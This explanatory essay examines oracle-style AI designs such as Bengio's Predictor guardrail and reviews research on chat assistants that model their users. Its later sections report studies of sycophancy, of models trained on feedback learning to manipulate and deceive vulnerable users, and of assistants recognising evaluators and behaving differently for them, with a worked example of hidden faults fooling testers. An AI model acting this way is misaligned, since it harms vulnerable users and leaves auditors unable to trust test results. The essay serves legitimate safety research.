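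The explanation comes later and is informal. The Predictor learns what a statement means from everything the statement helps to explain. "The tunnel is dry" has to fit the humidity readings, the French translation, the rival claim that the tunnel is flooded, and what various people said about it. The same words appear in the contractor's claim and in the hidden statement that might explain it, so the shortest explanation of the data gives them the same meaning in both. A private meaning, such as "the tunnel looks dry on camera", would fit some records but need a special explanation for the pump that ran all night. Training favours short explanations, so it should favour the ordinary meaning.

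This argument is reasonable, but it holds only while the ordinary meaning requires fewer resources than the alternative. Bengio and colleagues therefore list its conclusion as an assumption: with enough data and computation, the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify it, and any remaining ambiguity will show up as uncertainty. They suggest testing this with pairs of queries that differ in one respect, such as a paraphrase, or "someone said *x*" in place of "*x*". When asked after his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meanings of hidden statements might drift. He had arguments against this possibility but couldn't completely rule it out.

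Wiblin raised a related doubt about whether the Predictor's skill would carry over between subjects. Most of the records marked as facts will come from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences, while many of the questions people care about concern psychology or politics. He could imagine the skill carrying over well or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if it failed, the Predictor would have low confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe way to fail, but it requires the Predictor's confidence to drop when it lacks knowledge. If the Predictor had learned to interpret words differently from the people who use them, it could give wrong answers with high confidence.

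Uncertainty about meaning is also less of a problem for a guardrail than for an oracle. Suppose someone asks about the statement "the tablet is safe". The Predictor gives 70% probability to the reading "safe for most adults", which is 98% likely to be true, and 30% to "safe with her other medicine", which is 5% likely to be true. The average is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 70%. A guardrail would rightly treat that as too doubtful. But the person asking can't distinguish it from a 70% probability for a single clear claim, and it isn't the right answer to either question she might have meant. The system can show her the Explainer's hidden statements along with the number, and these statements might reveal the two readings.

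### Who writes the statement

Few people phrase their questions as true-or-false statements. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the scaffold will convert a user's question into a form the Predictor can use, but the July paper doesn't describe the method. How much information about the questioner the scaffold needs depends on that method.

If users write their own statements, the scaffold needs no information about the users. Writing these statements is easier than writing Lean, but users would have to notice for themselves that "safe" is ambiguous.

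The scaffold could instead have the Predictor interpret the question. What someone wants to know is a hidden fact about the world, and the paper counts people's intentions among the things the Predictor can estimate. For each possible reading, the scaffold could query the Predictor for a probability, such as the probability that "the person who typed this wants to know whether the tablet is safe with her other medicine". It would then use the most likely reading or ask her to choose. The barista makes the same inference, but the Predictor has a much better model of people. The scaffold's code could be simple, because all the knowledge of people would be in a component that gains nothing from the answer.

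Of the designs considered so far, this one comes closest to escaping the dilemma, because it would let a system use a detailed model of humans to understand a question without giving it a reason to misuse that model. But some person or system still has to write the list of readings.

An existing chat assistant would be the easiest source of such a list and of a fluent final reply, but companies train chat assistants partly on people's approval, so using one would bring back the stake in influencing people that the Predictor lacks. The assistant would also write every word the user reads, the same problem as with the interpreter that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered in 2012. The paper allows a scaffold to call an untrusted model while the Predictor checks that model's output, and it accepts that the combined system may then be an agent.

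The guardrail can catch some misreadings. Suppose the scaffold takes "safe" to mean "safe for most adults" and gets 98%. Before releasing the number, it queries the Predictor about the likely consequences. If the context mentions the questioner's other medicine, the Predictor can foresee that she will take both, and the scaffold will withhold the answer. This works only if the Predictor has a good model of the questioner, including how she will react to a number, which is the knowledge that designers wanted to keep out of an oracle.

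### Choosing among true answers

"What should I do about my blood pressure?" is harder, because there is no single statement to check. Many true statements are relevant, including that the tablet lowers blood pressure, that it is dangerous with her other medicine, and that exercise helps. The Predictor can estimate how likely each is to be true, but that doesn't show which she needs to hear.

To rank answers by usefulness, the scaffold would have to query the Predictor with a question like "How likely is she to be well in a year if the system tells her this?" It would then be choosing answers for their effect on the person asking, using a detailed human model. An honest Predictor could support ranking answers by her health, which would make the scaffold a helpful answerer, or by her spending, which would make it a seller.

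The paper lists acceptable criteria for a scaffold, including fit to the training data, calibration, fixed tests and predicted harm. None of them measures how useful an answer is to the person asking. Bengio and colleagues say their requirement is enough for their own analysis and leave more capable scaffolds for later. They therefore analyse a system that rates statements and sometimes stays silent. Deciding what a person needs to be told is a further task, and doing it well means choosing answers partly by their effects.

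Doing this in code still has an advantage, because an auditor could read the criterion. But a criterion such as "her health" relies on the Predictor's estimates, and a scaffold that searches thousands of wordings for the highest score will tend to find the ones that the Predictor overrates. Bengio discussed a version of this problem with Wiblin, in which an AI that others had trained separately to pursue goals might learn where the guardrail makes mistakes and exploit them, as people do when they trick chatbots. He plans to train the goal-seeking part and the guardrail together in one network, and to have the system reject any question on which it has low confidence in its own estimate.

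That plan also bears on an objection raised at his 2025 talk. An audience member asked whether an AI that can predict what agents would do is already capable of agency. Bengio replied that the danger arises only if someone asks what an agent would do, and that users can keep to factual questions. That doesn't seem to be enough, because "Would this action achieve that goal?" is a factual question, and anyone can build an agent by asking it about many actions and taking the best one. Bengio acknowledges this in the later interview and intends to build such an agent with a safety goal included, but anyone else with access to the Predictor could build one without that goal.

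### What LawZero has built

The July paper is theoretical. It sets out requirements for the program that marks the data but gives no finished method, and it reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers, including one about experiments on other developers' language models, but didn't mention a Predictor that anyone could use.

Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and the marked data. The second is much cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantee. It may also be hard to show that the further training does not make the models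 less able, because LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard tests after even a little more training, whatever the data. Bengio suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests.

In July, the chip company Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate the main components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, so the first product won't be an oracle. People would still ask chat assistants their questions, and the Predictor would check the replies.

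## Chat assistants that model their users

Companies build chat assistants in almost the opposite way from the early oracle designs. They train a language model to predict human writing, then train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies, without trying to keep it ignorant of people. The assistant interprets each question itself and can ask users what they meant. It also accepts questions that the other designs exclude, such as whether to take a job or how to word a warning so patients heed it.

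An answerer like this already contains a detailed human model, so researchers can use it to test step 3 of the dilemma, the claim that a human model good enough to understand questions is good enough, or nearly, to manipulate people. But an experiment may show what an assistant can do, what it does once researchers have trained or told it to persuade, or what it does when nobody has asked it to influence anyone. These results can differ, because an assistant that can argue people out of their opinions when told to might never try otherwise.

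### Reading a user's age from a model's activity

A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its reply from them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations alone. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for a model of the questioner inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imagined users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. The best probe for each attribute was right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used to train the probes.

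They then edited the activations so that the model would treat the user as, for example, younger or poorer, and asked it 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 compared the replies produced under opposite edits and correctly identified which edit had produced which reply in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before the edit, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's social class to low.

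A user who got that reply might book a slower journey without knowing a faster one existed. Nothing suggests that the false statement served any aim of the assistant's, so it isn't manipulation in the sense defined earlier. But it shows that an assistant's model of its user can change what it states as fact, as well as its tone.

A probe can succeed because the information is already in the user's words. If a user mentions homework and bedtime, a program that merely counted words could guess that the user is a child. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four well-known claims based on probes, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics. Some held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show by itself that the model inferred anything about the user. The edits are better evidence, because the answers changed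 even though the wording stayed the same.

Probes trained on invented conversations can also do badly on natural ones. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. People rarely state who they are, and what a model infers about a user from an ordinary chat seems to differ from what it represents when given that information explicitly.

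In their own method, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each natural conversation and record the probability it gives each option. They then train two small maps. One compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers, and the other writes those numbers into a copy of the model that hasn't been given the conversation. Training adjusts the maps until the copy gives the same answers about the user as the original. The 128 numbers then encode what the original inferred about the user, correctly or not.

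Holmov and colleagues did this for 13 attributes in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an edit of the same size to the raw activations. Editing the 128 numbers also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time.

The list goes well beyond demographics to include the user's emotional state, how much they trust AI, how forgiving they are of its mistakes, and whether they want the truth or just confirmation of their existing views. Both a helpful assistant and a manipulator could use all of this information.

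Larger models represent their users too. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on how its models work, describes training one copy of a model to put the model's activations into words and another copy to rebuild the activations from those words. The researchers tried this on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and the resulting descriptions mentioned traits of the user such as gender.

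### Editing the user out

If researchers can edit an assistant's model of the questioner, a builder might hope to delete that model and keep everything else. How well this works depends on how much the assistant relies on the model to understand questions.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried something close to this with film recommendations. They used pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints, such as a festival or a piece of slang, about the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They computed a direction for each hint from the difference between the model's activations in the two versions, then removed that direction while the model wrote its list. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest setting reduced the share of films associated with the hinted race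 by 9 percentage points in one set of conversations and 13 in another. Across the three models they edited, scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by at most 2.8 points. Telling a model to ignore demographics usually worked less well, and in Mistral-7B it sometimes increased stereotyping.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, studied a more basic signal, the model's recognition that it is addressing someone at all. They examined its role in sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. When they weakened the signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's score for validating people who asked whether they had behaved badly fell from 0.50 to 0.25, and the rate at which it abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them fell slightly, from 72% to 67%. They found no meaningful loss in how well the model followed instructions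 or held a conversation.

For assistants that store notes about their users between conversations, a gentler edit may reduce sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that replacing the stored memories with a summary written by a language model cut the rate of sycophancy to 45% of its former level on a set of science questions and to 57% on a set of moral ones. The summary still gave the assistant some information about the user's past chats.

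These results suggest that parts of the assistant's model of the questioner can be removed without much harm. But an exam question means the same thing whoever asks it, so an exam score is weak evidence of whether the assistant still understands what people want. A more direct test would reuse the stories in which a friend asks for a blanket for different purposes. If the edited assistant still changed its suggestion to suit the purpose, it would have kept the part of the model that matters for interpreting a request as intended.

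Removing information about a user's age and race would probably do little harm to an assistant's understanding of questions, because these traits rarely determine what a question means. But Yan and colleagues point out that a child who asks for a film should get one suitable for children, and that removing the signal for age could remove this protection along with the stereotypes.

A builder would ideally keep the assistant's model of people's purposes and delete its model of their weaknesses, but a result from Holmov and colleagues makes this look difficult. In all three of their models, the direction that separates benign users from adversarial ones nearly coincides with the one that separates trusting users from sceptical ones. Forgiving and friendly users also lie along almost the same line. Deleting the estimate of how trusting someone is would therefore also damage the estimate of what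 they intend, which the models use when deciding whether to refuse a request.

The data may partly explain this. More than half the training conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts, whose writers were probably also hostile and distrustful. In a collection with more trusting people who mean harm and more sceptical people who don't, the directions might be more distinct.

### Does knowing someone make them easier to persuade?

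If manipulation depends on detailed knowledge of the individual, an assistant that knows more about someone should be better at changing their mind. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people in short online debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 had instructions to use this information "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

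When participants faced GPT-4 with access to their personal data, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they faced a human without that data (95% confidence interval 26% to about 161%). When GPT-4 lacked the data, the odds were 21.9% higher than with the same baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

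Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data gives an odds ratio of 1.812/1.219, or about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by roughly 49%. The original paper called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the difference was not significant (P = 0.07). The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data might have been useless or might have more than doubled the odds. The advantage over human opponents stands, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of it came from knowing the participant.

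*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise answer from a much larger study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to move the participant towards a particular position. They measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared the participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

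Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by an average of 8.34 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth as much. The researchers tried giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with personal data, and using that data to select its replies. None of these methods added more than one point.

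Other changes mattered more. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.60 points. For open models, using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn added 2.32 points. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison.

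So a file on the user added little, but models without one could still get information about the person from the conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns, long enough for people to reveal a good deal about what they think and why. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. Some of this advantage may come from answering the particular objections a person raises, though a conversation also has room for more facts. The experiment therefore measured how much extra personal data helped a model that already had a lot of information about people and could get more as it went, and it didn't include a model that had none.

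Earlier work on single messages is also mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to psychological traits, including personality and moral values. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* notes that tailoring political messages to demographics may give only a limited advantage. Knowing what someone values may help more than knowing their age, or tailoring may work better for selling products than for changing political opinions.

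In the large study's political conversations, coarse knowledge of a person was mostly enough for steering them, as it is for understanding a request. This bears on the objection to step 3 that steering takes finer knowledge. Giving people plenty of apparently relevant facts persuaded them, and the same approach worked on most people. Hiding the user's profile from an oracle would have reduced its persuasive power by about half a point.

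Persuading people with sound evidence isn't manipulation, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Most users would object to being persuaded by false claims. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained. The models were instructed to persuade, so these results are evidence of what they can do, not of what they do when someone asks an ordinary question.

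AI has since become more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study, compared AI with ordinary participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. An assistant that understands questions well enough for everyday use can therefore also argue better than almost anyone its user will meet.

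### Learning whom to manipulate

Companies train assistants to please people, though not usually to change their political opinions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) examined what could happen if companies went further and trained on direct user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with simulated users in several settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better feedback. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

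An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation. An honest reply pleases 70% of users in both groups, while a manipulative reply pleases 95% of the vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest, who see through it. An assistant that is honest with everyone gets 70% approval, one that manipulates everyone gets 21.5%, and one that manipulates only the vulnerable users gets 70.5%. If the assistant couldn't tell the users apart, honesty would get the most approval, but a model of the questioner lets it gain approval by manipulating only those who are vulnerable.

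Such a model mattered much less in the political experiments. The difference probably comes from how much people vary in what persuades them. A persuader gains little from knowing whom it is talking to when the same facts persuade nearly everyone, but if a tactic works on a few people and repels the others, its main task is to find those few. If so, hiding personal information from an oracle would offer little protection against broad persuasion but more against this kind of targeting.

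Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to notice. In the example, the company sees average approval rise by half a point, which looks like a small improvement. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations will see about two vulnerable users on average, and has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing none.

Williams and Carroll chose the feedback and built the vulnerabilities into their simulated users. Their result shows that rewarding approval can train an assistant to use its model of a user to manipulate them, even when no one asks it to. It doesn't show how often commercial training has done this, since companies also use other sources of feedback and test their models before release.

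### Flattery and deference

Of the things deployed assistants do unprompted, sycophancy is the closest to what Williams and Carroll's models learned. Researchers usually attribute it to the ratings used in training. People rate replies that agree with them higher, so the training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. On this account, sycophancy is a mild version of what those models learned.

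Experiments from 2026 suggest that ratings are only part of the cause of flattery. Sun and colleagues took Gemma-2-9B, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it on sample conversations. Its score for validating users when they asked for advice rose from 0.04 to 0.29. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies raised it only to 0.32, so most of the flattery seems to have come from learning to answer someone.

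The flattery also didn't depend on who the user was. Sun and colleagues labelled the user "John" throughout training and then tried other names, and the model was about as sycophantic towards the others as towards John. An assistant can therefore flatter a user with almost no information about them, and hiding the user's identity wouldn't stop the flattery.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked whether deference to a user's false beliefs is an attempt to win approval. They gave four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the user made the claim, but did so far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and such a source supported different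 wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to adopt the source's.

Shapira and colleagues then told the model in one version that the user would see its answer, and in another that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both. An assistant seeking the user's approval should have deferred less when the user wouldn't see its answer. The result counts against calling such deference manipulation, which requires choosing an answer for its effect on the user. But the ratings may still have caused the deference, because a habit that a model picked up by pleasing raters could persist when there is nobody to please.

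The researchers concluded that deference is a misapplication of the useful ability to revise an answer in the light of new information. In their tests, Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 was also less responsive to a credible source, changing its answer 27% of the time compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. It was less likely than Sonnet 5 to change its answer even when the source was right. In smaller open models, the researchers reduced sycophancy by deleting a tiny set of weights that supported it, but this also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

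Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found much the same when they tried to train sycophancy out of a model. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when shown evidence. After training to resist pressure, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct itself when given a reference note.

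The trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training made the same model give in 41.9 points less often and correct itself 9.6 points more often. Training on both goals at once helped in many cases, but every model tested failed to improve on both in at least one of the four question sets.

This is an awkward version of step 3 for an oracle. The assistant needs to take the user's words seriously to understand the question, but doing so also lets the user's mistakes into the answer. Suppose a user asks which dose of a tablet to take and wrongly assumes that it is safe with her other medicine. The assistant needs to accept what she says about her symptoms but not her assumption that the combination is safe.

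Flattery can do harm even if the assistant has no aim in flattering. Sun and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, whose main findings are in its title. Dependence is a particular problem for an oracle, because much of its safety was supposed to come from people checking its answers and sometimes ignoring them.

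### When the assistant recognises its judge

Kumar and Garrabrant worried that an AI that models people would also model the people who audit it. Assistants now do this to some extent without anyone telling them to. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names, email addresses and professions of 280 users. This resembles normal use, since Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model the user's email address. The researchers then set the models tasks that had nothing to do with who was asking: predicting their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating their chances of solving hard problems, grading replies and handling requests that might be harmful.

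With well-known AI researchers, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and they graded replies a little more harshly. Individual names had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Invented people with jobs at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in confidence. Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, so the effect isn't limited to Claude.

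Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in their tests, and, as they say, companies probably did not train for these shifts deliberately. But the shifts are a problem for auditors. A famous safety researcher may see slightly different behaviour from what ordinary users see. Tests full of invented names and companies could miss behaviour that a model shows only to real people in important positions.

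Reading the reasoning that models write before they answer would usually not catch this. In the main experiment, a judging model found an explicit mention of being in an evaluation in 1.5% of 14,066 trials, and an explicit mention of who the user was in 0.84%. Such remarks used to be common in some models. In the comparison across 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of its reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, though their answers still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception among recent models, mentioning it in 63%.

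Counting a model's remarks about tests can also miss cases where it behaves well because someone might check. OpenAI distinguishes a model that behaves better because it knows it is in a test from one that reasons more broadly about how someone might check its behaviour. The second kind of model might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch a violation, without deciding whether the situation is real. It would behave well in the test and wherever it expected a monitor, but perhaps not elsewhere.

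In Shapira and colleagues' experiment with a private grader, by contrast, changing who would see the answer made little difference. The two findings are compatible. A factual question has a right answer, and the models in that experiment believed that their score depended only on getting it. The question of how confident a model is in its own future conduct has a much less definite answer, so the listener's identity has more room to affect it.

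So far the evidence shows that assistants recognise some of their testers and behave a little differently for them. It doesn't show that assistants hide faults from testers, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant feared. If an assistant did, its test results could be very misleading. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations, recognises 90% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their trials, and if the assistant never mentioned recognising the tests, they would have no reason to doubt that figure.

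Experiments on today's assistants provide only limited evidence about much stronger systems. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation would make a model only 1.59 points more persuasive. But they measured short conversations about politics with paid volunteers, using models from 2025 or earlier. An oracle's users might consult it for years on matters they can't check, and a stronger system might find methods of persuasion that nobody has thought to test. Researchers removed information about the user from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and a more capable model might infer it again from the conversation.

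A system that knows it is being tested can also hide an ability, but it can't display one it lacks. If a much stronger oracle were very good at manipulating volunteers, its builders would learn that step 3 holds for it, but if it did badly, they would still have to find out whether it had recognised the test.
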